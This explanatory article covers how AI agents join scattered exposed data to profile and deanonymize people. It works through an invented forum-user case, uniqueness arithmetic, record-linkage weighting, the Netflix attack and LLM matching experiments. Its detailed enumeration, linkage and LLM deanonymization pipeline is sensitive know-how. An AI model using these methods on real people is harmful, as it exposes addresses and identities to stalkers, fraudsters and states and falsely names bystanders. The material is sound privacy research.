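# AI Agents and the Aggregation of Individually Harmless Exposed Data

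## What exposed data is and how the pieces are joined

In the study of privacy, aggregation means joining separate facts about a person into a fuller picture than any one of them gives. The facts can be as ordinary as a race result, a forum post about gardening or a username from a shop that closed years ago. Each does little harm alone, but together they can reveal where someone lives, who their relatives are, or who writes under a pseudonym. Joining them used to take a skilled person hours or days, so it mostly happened to people someone had a strong reason to investigate. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as web search and code, now do much of that work cheaply. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from little more than a name and an affiliation and produces a profile within ten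 minutes for under three dollars.

### Four kinds of exposed data

Exposed data is information about people that outsiders can obtain by any means. The term is broader than "public data" because it includes material that nobody meant to publish.

Much exposed data sits on pages anyone can read. People post some of it themselves, and employers, universities, clubs and relatives, whom Chen and colleagues call "unwitting enablers", add more. For example, a university newsletter may name scholarship winners for publicity, and its editors would not consider anything in it sensitive. The newsletter tends to stay online, and a winner cannot easily make the university take it down.

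Interfaces that answer queries expose other facts. A sign-up form may reveal that an e-mail address already has an account. A messaging service may return a profile picture for a phone number so that friends can find each other. A stranger learns almost nothing from looking up one number, but these lookups become a problem when someone runs them on every number.

Some data is also for sale. Data brokers assemble detailed consumer profiles, and face-search services index photographs from across the web, as Paleka, Lermen and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026). The idea that each piece is harmless is weakest here, because a broker's file already combines many pieces, and the buyer pays to avoid having to join them.

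Breach corpora are collections of records stolen from one or more services and later traded, published or made searchable. Some of these records, such as medical files, are seriously harmful by themselves. A more ordinary record holds an e-mail address, a username and an old password for a forgotten forum account. The password may no longer work, but the record still links the username to the e-mail address, and that link can connect other records. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built could consult services that search past leaks, according to Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*.

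When a piece of data is harmless, it is usually because it lacks something, such as a name, or because only a certain audience was likely to read it. Chen and colleagues use the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting where people shared it, about who may pass it on, to whom, and for what purpose. Runners expect other runners to read the race results, so on this theory the club does nothing wrong by posting them. The violation occurs when a stranger takes the results into another setting and combines them with something else.

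### From pieces to an address

Aggregation has four steps. *Enumeration* is querying a service with every possible identifier, such as every phone number, to learn which exist and what information comes with them. *Collection* is saving the results and any other pages that might be relevant. *Record linkage* is deciding whether two records in different sources describe the same person. *Inference* is drawing a conclusion that no source contains. Many investigations don't need enumeration, and investigators often collect more data after making an inference.

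An invented case shows the whole sequence. Marta Lind lives in the fictional town of Ostrey. On a gardening forum she writes as "quietheron" and never gives her name. A stranger wants to know who quietheron is and where she lives, and can get at four facts:

- In May, quietheron mentions that she came third among the women over fifty in the Ostrey ten-kilometre race.
- The race organiser's results page lists every runner by name, sex, age group and finishing place.
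- In August, quietheron is pleased that the council has finally allowed her greenhouse, having refused the first design.
- The council's planning register holds the address and a description of each building project, without the applicant's name. It displays a case only to a visitor who enters the case number.

None of these contains both a name and an address. The stranger first enumerates the register by entering all 640 of the year's case numbers, which run in sequence. The stranger then collects the data, saving the resulting list with the race results and quietheron's posts, and makes two links. Only one woman over fifty came third, and the results page gives her name as Marta Lind. Two households applied to build greenhouses that year, but only the one at 14 Towpath Lane had an earlier refusal. The stranger infers that Marta Lind lives at 14 Towpath Lane.

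The link through the race is strong if quietheron told the truth about her result. The link through the greenhouse is weaker, because she may have built it in her mother's garden. The stranger also needs the complete register to rule out a second greenhouse with the same history. With only half of it, 14 Towpath Lane would be one candidate among an unknown number.

Chen and colleagues give a similar case from academic life. Someone posts a screenshot of an acceptance e-mail from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and says it is their first paper. Another post from the same account praises the food near campus, and the platform shows that it was posted from a city with only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with affiliations and the order of authors, so combining these details reveals the poster's name. Chen and colleagues call this "aggregated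 mosaic information". They distinguish it from facts that a keyword search finds directly and from facts that a reader can infer from a single text. Their scheme ranks facts by how hard they are to discover, so a phone number on a public page falls in the shallowest tier even though it may be what a harasser wants most.

### What scripts could do and what agents add

Programmers automated parts of this long ago. If two tables share a column of e-mail addresses or phone numbers, a few lines of code can match the rows for millions of people at almost no cost. Scripts also routinely handle enumeration and bulk collection. But matching requires a shared key, and somebody has to write separate collection code for each site and repair it when the layout changes. Marta's case has no shared key, because a forum post about a greenhouse and a row in a planning register have no column in common.

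That gap protected pseudonymous accounts for years. Deanonymization means finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or a record stripped of names. According to Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, it used to require either structured data that an algorithm could match or long manual work by skilled investigators, who reserved it for high-value targets.

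Language models can infer facts that the free text doesn't state. Chen and colleagues reproduce a blog post whose writer complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection waiting for a hook turn. The passage contains no place name, so a script that searches for city names would find nothing. A model can infer that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

An agent can also form a guess and then look for evidence. According to Antipov, Paleka and colleagues' system starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name, then proposes and tests hypotheses as it searches. It worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's e-mail domain, which abbreviated the street name and ended in the house number. The volunteer doubted that the address was recorded anywhere online.

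An agent also doesn't need custom code for each site. It can read a results page or a council register much as a visitor would, and it can write a script where that would be quicker. Scripts and agents therefore differ less in technique than in who adapts when a source is in an awkward format. The agent can now do this work, which used to require a programmer.

Lermen and colleagues observe that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that what has changed is the cost. A patient neighbour could have found Marta Lind, but would not have done the same for every other member of the gardening forum.

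An agent's flexibility in matching records causes its own errors. A join on e-mail addresses fails in fairly predictable ways, for example when a couple shares an account, but an agent can build a persuasive link from very little evidence. Antipov reports that in one of the dossiers (written profiles of a single named person) from the study by Paleka and colleagues, the agent identified a Facebook page that someone had made for a house cat as the profile of the volunteer's sister.

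### Precision and recall

An attacker can name the wrong person or decline to name anyone, so researchers report two figures rather than a single success rate. *Precision* is the share of the attacker's named matches that are correct. *Recall* is the share of matchable people whom the attacker matches correctly.

Suppose an attacker tries to match 200 forum accounts to their owners, all of whom are in the candidate pool, the set of people the attacker searches for matches. The attacker names someone for 50 accounts, abstains on the other 150, and is right 45 times. Precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. An attacker who names someone for all 200 accounts and is right 80 times has a precision of 40% and a recall of 40%. Attackers can trade precision against recall by changing how confident they must be before naming someone.

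Real forums also have members who are not in the pool. If we add 800 such accounts to the example and the cautious attacker wrongly names someone for one in twenty of them, there are 40 more errors. Precision drops to 45 out of 90, or 50%, while recall stays at 22.5%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments assume every account has a true match in the pool, which they call a best case. Precision may be lower on a site where most members have no match. The additional errors harm bystanders, because each false match attaches a stranger's posts to somebody's name.

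### The mosaic effect and practical obscurity

Writers on privacy and secrecy had names for both parts of Marta's problem well before language models. The *mosaic effect* occurs when separate facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The idea comes from intelligence work, and US agencies began citing it in the 1970s as a reason to withhold apparently harmless records. In a 2005 abstract that appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, David Pozen called it a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little or no use to whoever holds them become significant when combined with other items.

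*Practical obscurity* is the protection people have when facts about them are public but hard to find and combine. The phrase comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, which let the FBI withhold a man's criminal history even though the arrests in it were on public record. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

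In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) applied the idea to the internet. They treat information as obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, access without a barrier such as a password, identification of the person concerned, and clarity to an outsider. Quietheron's posts were searchable and openly accessible but lacked identification, and an agent can close that kind of gap by reasoning. A password still keeps an agent out unless the agent has it or can get around it.

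A 2013 essay at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society conceded that competent and determined searchers can always get past obscurity, and argued that its value lies in deterring everyone less committed. Paleka and colleagues build on this idea, writing that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". Lermen and colleagues go further and conclude that practical obscurity no longer holds for pseudonymous users. That conclusion calls for some caution, because others have announced the end of obscurity before. Hartzog and Stutzman cite scholars who argued in 2002 and 2008 that the internet and search engines had nearly eliminated it, yet their own 2013 work found that people still relied on obscurity, perhaps more than on anything else. Obscurity comes in degrees, and each tool that made searching easier has removed some of it.

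### Who wants the pieces joined

The press lost the 1989 case. A CBS News correspondent had asked for the file and could have obtained arrest information at local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) notes that the man whose file it was allegedly had connections with organized crime and a corrupt congressman. Reporters have good reason to assemble scattered records about such people, and *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* criticises practical obscurity for limiting the computer's potential to "democratize information". Fraud investigators also depend on linking records, for example to show that several claimants are the same person.

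Ordinary people can also use aggregation on themselves. Chen and colleagues present their agent as an auditing tool that shows people what data about them is exposed, which sources it came from and how serious the risk is. Their list of hostile motives includes targeted phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and harassment. It also includes commercial uses that are harder to judge, by recruiters who screen candidates in bulk and platforms that add data from elsewhere to their users' profiles. Lermen and colleagues add stalkers who look for a known person's pseudonymous account. Paleka and colleagues worry most that cheap dossiers would give governments power over what people dare to say.

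If an agent needs only a name and an affiliation, a stranger can use it on someone as easily as that person can use it on themselves. However, someone auditing their own exposure can immediately spot errors that a stranger might miss, such as a cat identified as a sister.

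## Why a few details identify a person, and what a lower cost changes

### Counting in bits

In information theory, bits measure how far a detail narrows a search. A detail that rules out half the possible targets provides one bit, and one that rules out three quarters provides two. In general, a detail true of a fraction p of people provides log₂(1/p) bits. Because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, roughly 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive.

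Suppose, with invented figures, that a stranger knows Marta Lind's date of birth, town and job. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, one person in 29,200 shares hers, so the date gives 14.8 bits of information. Her town, Ostrey, has 40,000 inhabitants, or one in 200,000 of the world's people, which adds 17.6 bits for a total of 32.4. On average, between one and two people fit both details. Marta is a veterinary nurse, as is one person in 1,000, which adds 10 bits and brings the total to 42.4. The chance that anyone else in Ostrey fits all three details is about one in 700.

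The spare bits are useful because they make it less likely that two people share the same combination of details. If eight billion people were assigned at random to eight billion equally likely combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination to themselves.

Adding bits this way assumes the details are independent, and they often aren't. If Ostrey has a big animal hospital and one resident in 100 is a veterinary nurse, the job adds only 6.6 bits for someone who already knows the person's town. "Retired" adds almost nothing to a birth date in 1938. The correct sum uses the rarity of each new detail among the people who fit the earlier ones.

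### How many people are unique

*Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that a US ZIP (postal) code, sex and full date of birth together carry 29.7 bits of information. Fewer than 29 bits would be enough to distinguish everyone in the country. The calculation assumes independence in several places, so the census is a better guide.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from 1990 census tables that ZIP code, birth date and sex together probably singled out 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Details like these are called quasi-identifiers, because they don't name a person but help single one out in combination. Sweeney also showed how someone could use them to put names to records. Many states collected hospital records that included ZIP code, birth date and sex but no name.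 Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, and it had the same three fields next to each voter's name and address. These fields allowed 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters, so about 86% of the voters would have had a unique combination even if the voters had been spread across them at random.

Sweeney's estimate of 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006) repeated it in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap without the details of Sweeney's method, but suspected it came from the 1990 tables, because their ZIP code data came from a sample and grouped ages into five-year bands. Lermen and colleagues still cite 87%, but 63% is safer to quote because Golle described the method fully and others can replicate it.

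Golle also found that the share of unique people drops from 63% to 0.2% when only the year of birth is known, not the full date. People who aren't unique may still share their details with only a few others. Sex, county and full birth date single out 14.8% of Americans, but 43.6% are in a group of five or fewer who share all three.

Movements are even more distinctive. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in phone location records covering 1.5 million. Critics objected that the dataset was small. One of them, El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

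Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of records from a million people. Uniqueness fell slowly as they added people. Their model estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove was only 22%, though a fifth point raised it to 87%. They also tried El Emam's method on their data. Given a sample of 200,000 people and two points each, it predicted that 30% would be unique in the full million, but the real figure was about 70%. The method gives the lowest possible estimate because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double.

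That answers the critics about phone locations, but identification may work less well with other kinds of data. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) reports that researchers have shown identification from location traces or images works in large populations, but have not shown this for writing style or the apps on someone's phone. In one of its illustrations, a technique correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 candidates and 80% in a pool of 1,000, but is forecast to identify only 21% in a pool of 10,000. Counting bits explains why a few details can be enough to identify someone, but it is a poor way to predict how often an attack will succeed. The paper's forecasts were much more accurate than rules of thumb based on average bits.

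A unique trail also has no name attached. To link it to a person, an attacker needs some points already tied to that person, such as geotagged posts, and that person has to be in the data.

### Weighing agreement against disagreement

Real records contain typing errors, former surnames and old addresses, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. Anyone linking records therefore has to decide how much a mismatch should count. Fellegi and Sunter, working at Canada's national statistics bureau, developed a method for this in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

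Their method compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when the records describe the same person. The other, u, is the probability that it agrees when they describe different people. An agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and a disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A missing value adds nothing. Kirkendall, in *Weights in Computer Matching Applications and an Information Theoretic Point of View*, gives an example with three fields:

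| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.17 | −3.25 |
| First name | 0.85 | 0.10 | +3.09 | −2.58 |
| Sex | 0.95 | 0.45 | +1.08 | −3.46 |

The sum of the weights is then compared with two thresholds. A pair above the upper one is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and a pair in between is a possible link, which a person reviews. Kirkendall allows a 5% error rate in each direction, which puts the thresholds at about −1.9 and 2.7. Two records that agree on first name and sex but not on surname score 0.92, so a person has to review them. That seems right, since both records may belong to a woman who changed her surname when she married. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any error rates the user chooses, their rule sends the fewest pairs to manual review, which is expensive.

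Agreement on a rare value counts for more. When errors are uncommon, agreement on a surname that one person in 100 has adds about 6.6 bits, the same unit as before, and agreement on a surname that one in 100,000 has adds about 16.6. The warning about independence applies here too. As Kirkendall points out, two records with the same first name will usually agree on sex as well, so the example counts some of its evidence twice.

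A match can be improbable even when the score is high. Kirkendall shows that the odds of a match depend on the score and on the odds before anyone compared the records. Suppose a pool of 10,000 candidates contains exactly one right person. The starting odds for any candidate are about 1 to 10,000, or −13.3 on the same logarithmic scale. Agreement on all three fields in the table adds 8.3, which brings the total to −5.0, or odds of about 1 to 31. An agent that stopped at the first person with the right name and sex would nearly always have the wrong person.

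### The Netflix attack

Fellegi and Sunter's method suits files with a few fields in common. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released a different kind of data for a contest to improve its recommendations. The data contained about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, partly because it had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that an outsider who knew only a handful of a subscriber's ratings could find that subscriber's record.

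The attacker starts with a few films that the target has seen, along with rough ratings and dates. A program then scores every subscriber's record:

score = sum, over the known films, of (1 / log n) × closeness

Here n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. Closeness shrinks as the rating and date in the record differ more from what the attacker believes. Because the score is a sum, one wrong belief lowers it without ruling the record out.

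The program next compares the best score with the second best, and returns a match only if the gap is more than one and a half times the standard deviation of all the scores. Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the target might well be missing, and the best score would then belong to someone else. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the rule by deleting the target's record and running the program again. With enough known films, it usually returned no match, which was correct.

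Singling out one subscriber in the data takes about 19 bits of information. Eight films were enough to identify 99% of records, even when two of the films were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two films were enough for 68% of records when the dates were accurate to within three days. Adding up the bits for each film would not give these results, because the same people tend to watch the same films.

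In those tests the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix data itself. For a more realistic trial, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), keeping the sample small to respect the site's terms. Two of these users had very strong matches in the Netflix data. Their best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than two. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov presented the trial as a proof of concept. The 99% figure therefore describes how distinctive the records are, not the share of Netflix subscribers who were identified.

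The attack required data already organized as a table of films, ratings and dates. Lermen and colleagues use an adapted version of the attack as the baseline for their language models.

### When most targets have no match

Precision fell in the earlier forum example once most of the accounts had no owner in the candidate pool, which is the situation the Netflix rule guards against. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how far it falls. They write π for the share of targets who have a true match in the pool, and they use three error and success rates:

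- The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of matchable targets for whom the attacker names the wrong person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker names anyone at all.

Precision is then

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

A hypothetical attacker has a TPR of 45%, an FMR of 5% and an FPIR of 1%. If every target has a match, π is 1 and precision is 0.45/0.50, or 90%. If π is 0.001 and the attacker targets 100,000 accounts, only 100 of them have a match, and the attacker gets 45 of these right and 5 wrong. The attacker also wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 99,900 accounts, which adds 999 false matches. Precision falls to 45/1,049, or 4.3%, while recall stays at 45%.

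To get back to 90% precision at this π, the FPIR would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 20,000 with no loss of recall, even if the attacker never confused one matchable person with another. That would be hard because greater caution usually lowers recall, although in Lermen and colleagues' experiments some recall remained even when matches were very rare.

The value of π depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. For someone who compares 100,000 forum accounts with the staff list of a company that employs 100 people, π can't exceed 0.001 unless some employees have several accounts. For the stranger who read quietheron's post about the Ostrey race, π is close to 1, because the list of winners almost certainly includes quietheron. A dragnet therefore produces many more false accusations than a search for one person, even with the same software.

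### Who becomes worth profiling

Sweeney needed only twenty dollars and some patience, and Narayanan and Shmatikov needed only public data, yet strangers rarely identified people this way. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) offer an economic explanation in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, which covers for-profit cybercrime in general. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Tailoring an attack to one victim took skilled labour, so criminals could spend heavily on a single target such as a bank or send the same crude message to millions of people, but they could almost never tailor attacks to that many victims. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove this trade-off, since a model can read one victim's files closely and then do the same for the next.

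A dossier is worth making when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a fraudster believes that a good dossier adds one percentage point to the chance of cheating someone out of $2,000. The expected gain is $20. If an investigator charges $200, the fraudster leaves this person alone. If an agent does the work for $3, roughly what Chen and colleagues' agent cost, the dossier is worth making. In a town of 10,000 adults, the expected gain might exceed $200 for 20 people and $3 for 6,000, so the lower price alone would make another 5,980 people worth profiling.

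But the search is only one of the fraudster's costs. Suppose that checking the result takes $5 of somebody's time, approaching the target costs $10, and the risk of arrest is equivalent to another $5. The total then falls from $220 to $23, about a tenfold drop, although the search has become 67 times cheaper. Targeting the person worth $20 is unprofitable again, because the fraudster would lose $3.

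Checking costs much more per correct match when few of the targets are in the pool. The attacker in the low-π example had to check 1,049 named matches to find 45 correct ones. At $5 per check, each correct match would cost about $117 even if the search were free. Cheap agents therefore help most against people the attacker already has reason to expect in the pool.

Carlini and colleagues' figures don't include the cost of checking results. They ran language models over half a million e-mails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, to see what a thief could extract. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found a little over 300 passwords, with a precision just under 70%. A language model found more than 600 with a precision above 95%, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. By their calculation, the model is the better choice once a password is worth more than 40 cents,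 assuming a person filters out the false positives for free. Including the cost of that work would probably strengthen the case for the model here, because a smaller share of its results are false. Passwords are also unusually easy to check, since they either work or they don't, while there is no such test for a name matched to a pseudonym.

They also argue that unreliable models are good enough for crime, because an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. This is reasonable for a scammer who sends messages and ignores the people who don't reply. It is less convincing for a blackmailer, since a person wrongly matched to an embarrassing account has little reason to pay and a good reason to call the police. With a low π, the failure rate can also be closer to 96% than 10%. An attacker who doesn't care about mistakes can skip the checking, and the harm then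 falls on the people the agent wrongly names.

Carlini and colleagues expect models to write the tailored messages too, which would also lower the cost of acting on a dossier. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce legal risk, which probably grows with the number of victims, but a criminal beyond the reach of the victims' police can mostly ignore that risk.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants money. A stalker may want one address so much that weeks of searching were always worthwhile, and an agent supplies the skill to find it. A government that profiles its critics may face no legal risk at home and need no financial return. Cheaper searches therefore do add targets, but how many they add depends on who is searching and on factors such as legal risk that have little to do with the cost of a search.

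### Why older protections don't cover free text

Two well-known protections deal with the kinds of linkage described above. A table is *k-anonymous* if at least k records share every combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it. The publisher achieves this by making details coarser or deleting them, which can work well. By Golle's figures, the typical American under 50 is one of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth.

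Being in a group doesn't help if all its members have the same diagnosis, because anyone who knows that Marta is in the group knows her diagnosis. The publisher must also decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. Narayanan and Shmatikov object that nobody can do this for film ratings. A colleague may have heard about any of the films, so every column is a possible quasi-identifier. The records also differ so much that making them alike would leave little worth analysing.

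*Differential privacy* avoids having to guess what the attacker knows. It applies to a calculation, M, that includes some randomness. Take any two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. The calculation is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With an ε of 0.1, including Marta's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A health agency that wants to publish the number of people with diabetes in Ostrey can meet this standard by adding random noise, typically of about 10 in either direction. The noise hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it hides whether any particular person is in the count. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker has collected, but it weakens with each additional result published, because the ε values add up.

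Lermen and colleagues note that both ideas were designed for structured databases and don't account for attacks like theirs. Quietheron's posts, for example, have no columns, and any sentence in them may be a quasi-identifier, as the ones about the race and the greenhouse were. To make the posts k-anonymous, the forum would have to rewrite them until at least k members could have written each one. "I came third among the women over fifty" might become "I did well in a race", and few people would want to read a forum written that way.

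Differential privacy requires a custodian who withholds the raw data and releases only noisy answers. A forum publishes the raw data itself, so even if it released perfectly private statistics about its members, quietheron's posts would be just as readable as before.

Changing the posts now also wouldn't affect copies other people have saved. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has linked a Netflix subscriber's viewing history to a name, the subscriber can't safely discuss those films under a new pseudonym, because the discussion leads back to the old record. Marta has the same problem. If she deletes quietheron and opens a new account but mentions the greenhouse again, anyone who kept the list of planning cases can trace her to Towpath Lane.

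## Experiments that match accounts when the answer is known

To measure precision and recall, researchers need to know which matches are correct, but pseudonymous accounts don't show who owns them. Researchers who unmasked real people to check their results would cause the harm they wanted to study. Lermen and colleagues avoided both problems by using pairs of profiles that they already knew belonged to the same person. Some pairs were accounts that their owners had publicly linked, and the researchers made the rest by splitting single accounts in two. They then tested whether the attack could find each profile's match in a fixed pool of candidates.

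### How the attack works

Lermen and colleagues divide their attack into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. Suppose Marta Lind abandons quietheron and returns to the gardening forum under a new name. A stranger has saved quietheron's posts and wants to know which of 10,000 newer accounts is hers.

A language model first reads each account's posts and extracts a short profile of the writer. Quietheron's profile might read "woman over fifty, lives in Ostrey, runs races, built a greenhouse". The model leaves out remarks that reveal nothing about her, such as "thanks" or "lovely photo".

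The search stage narrows the pool cheaply, because asking a capable model to compare quietheron with all 10,000 accounts would be expensive. A program converts each profile into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "grows tomatoes under glass" should end up close to "built a greenhouse" even though the phrases have no words in common. The program measures how close two embeddings a and b are by their cosine similarity:

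similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in a and b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). The program shortlists the 15 or 100 accounts most similar to quietheron, depending on the experiment.

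A language model then reasons over the shortlist and picks the most likely match. It can notice contradictions, which embeddings handle badly. The formula may rate a man who lives in Ostrey, runs races and has a greenhouse as very similar to quietheron, but the model can reject him because he has just turned thirty. In two of the three experiments, a capable model then checked the chosen pair more closely.

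Calibration gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only matches that score above a chosen threshold. Embedding similarity is a poor confidence score. In one test, half of the accounts had a true match in the candidate pool and half had none. Lermen and colleagues ranked the accounts by the similarity of their best candidate, but this separated the two groups barely better than chance. They therefore asked language models to judge how plausible each match was.

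### Matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts

One experiment started from people's real names. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles that they could connect to Hacker News accounts through these links. They had a language model strip the Hacker News accounts of names, links and anything else that would lead straight to the owner in a web search. The model left in less specific details, such as universities, local cafés and the names of colleagues. The attack then had to find each person's account among about 89,000 active ones.

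The comparison method was the Netflix attack, adapted to use 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. As in the original attack, sharing a rare attribute counted for more than sharing a common one.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
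| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

A recall of 0.1% is one person out of 987. The adapted Netflix attack ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles, but it had no reliable way to tell these correct matches from its wrong ones, so an attacker who wanted high precision had to discard nearly all of the correct ones. Search alone had a milder form of the same problem. At 99% precision, reasoning helps mostly by identifying which matches to trust. This is also the only precision level in the table at which extra reasoning effort made a clear difference.

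The near-zero result for the classical method shows that the Netflix attack works poorly on data about people's careers. An older method based on writing style might still work, but Lermen and colleagues didn't test one.

In a separate test of how pool size affects the attack, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% with all 89,000 accounts. This appears to be the same task that produced the 45.1%, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that recall at 99% precision depends on very few mistakes. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches and at most four wrong ones, while 33.0% means about 326 correct matches and at most three wrong ones. One or two confident mistakes can therefore force the attacker to raise the threshold and lose dozens of correct matches. The published margin of error for the 45.1%, from 42.1% to 48.2%, doesn't account for this.

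At 90% precision the attacker can make about 60 mistakes, so a single one has little effect on the result. The two tests had similar recalls at that level, 54.2% and 55.2%. Recall of a little over half at 90% precision is therefore a safer summary of the experiment than either figure for 99% precision.

### Matching film fans by the films they discuss

Lermen and colleagues also tested the attack on a second dataset, which contained much less information about each person. They took 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted both in Reddit's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the large community as one profile and the posts in the smaller communities as another. A language model reduced each profile to a list of films, with dates and with ratings that it estimated from the tone of the posts. The lists left out anything else the person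 had revealed, such as a home town or a job.

With high reasoning effort, the attack reached a recall of 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. With low effort the figures were 5.2% and 1.4%. The averages are low mainly because most people had little in common with themselves. Nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places, and recall rose steeply with the number of shared films:

| Films mentioned in both profiles | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
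|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 68% of Netflix records from two films, far more than the 8.4% here for two to four films. But their attacker knew ratings and dates taken from the Netflix data itself. A remark on Reddit gives only a rough idea of how much someone liked a film, and it may be posted long after they saw it.

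The remarks contain details that a rating leaves out, and Lermen and colleagues use an invented film to show how these details help match accounts. Someone rates the film seven out of ten and loves one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gives it eight and praises the visuals, and another gives it six and mentions the same actor and rooftop. Both ratings are one point away from seven, so they don't distinguish the candidates, and the model picks the person who mentioned the rooftop.

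The low averages would be even lower for film fans in general. Lermen and colleagues left out anyone whose two profiles had no film in common, since nobody could match such a person by films alone.

### Matching an old account to a new one

The third dataset resembles Marta's attempt to start again under a new name. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users with at least three years of activity, split each user's comments into an earlier and a later part, and discarded a year of comments in between. The gap prevented the attack from matching people by the news they were discussing or by a temporary situation such as a job search. The attack had to match 5,000 earlier histories to their later parts in a pool of 10,000, half of which belonged to other people.

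| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack, using communities joined | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning over the shortlist | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and a tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The right history was among the 15 on the shortlist for about 80% of users, so the later stages could correctly match no more than that share. The biggest gain came from calibration. Lermen and colleagues ran a tournament between the proposed matches instead of asking a model how confident it was in each one. A small model chose the more plausible of two matches at a time, and a rating system like the one used for chess players turned the results into a ranking. The tournament took 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each.

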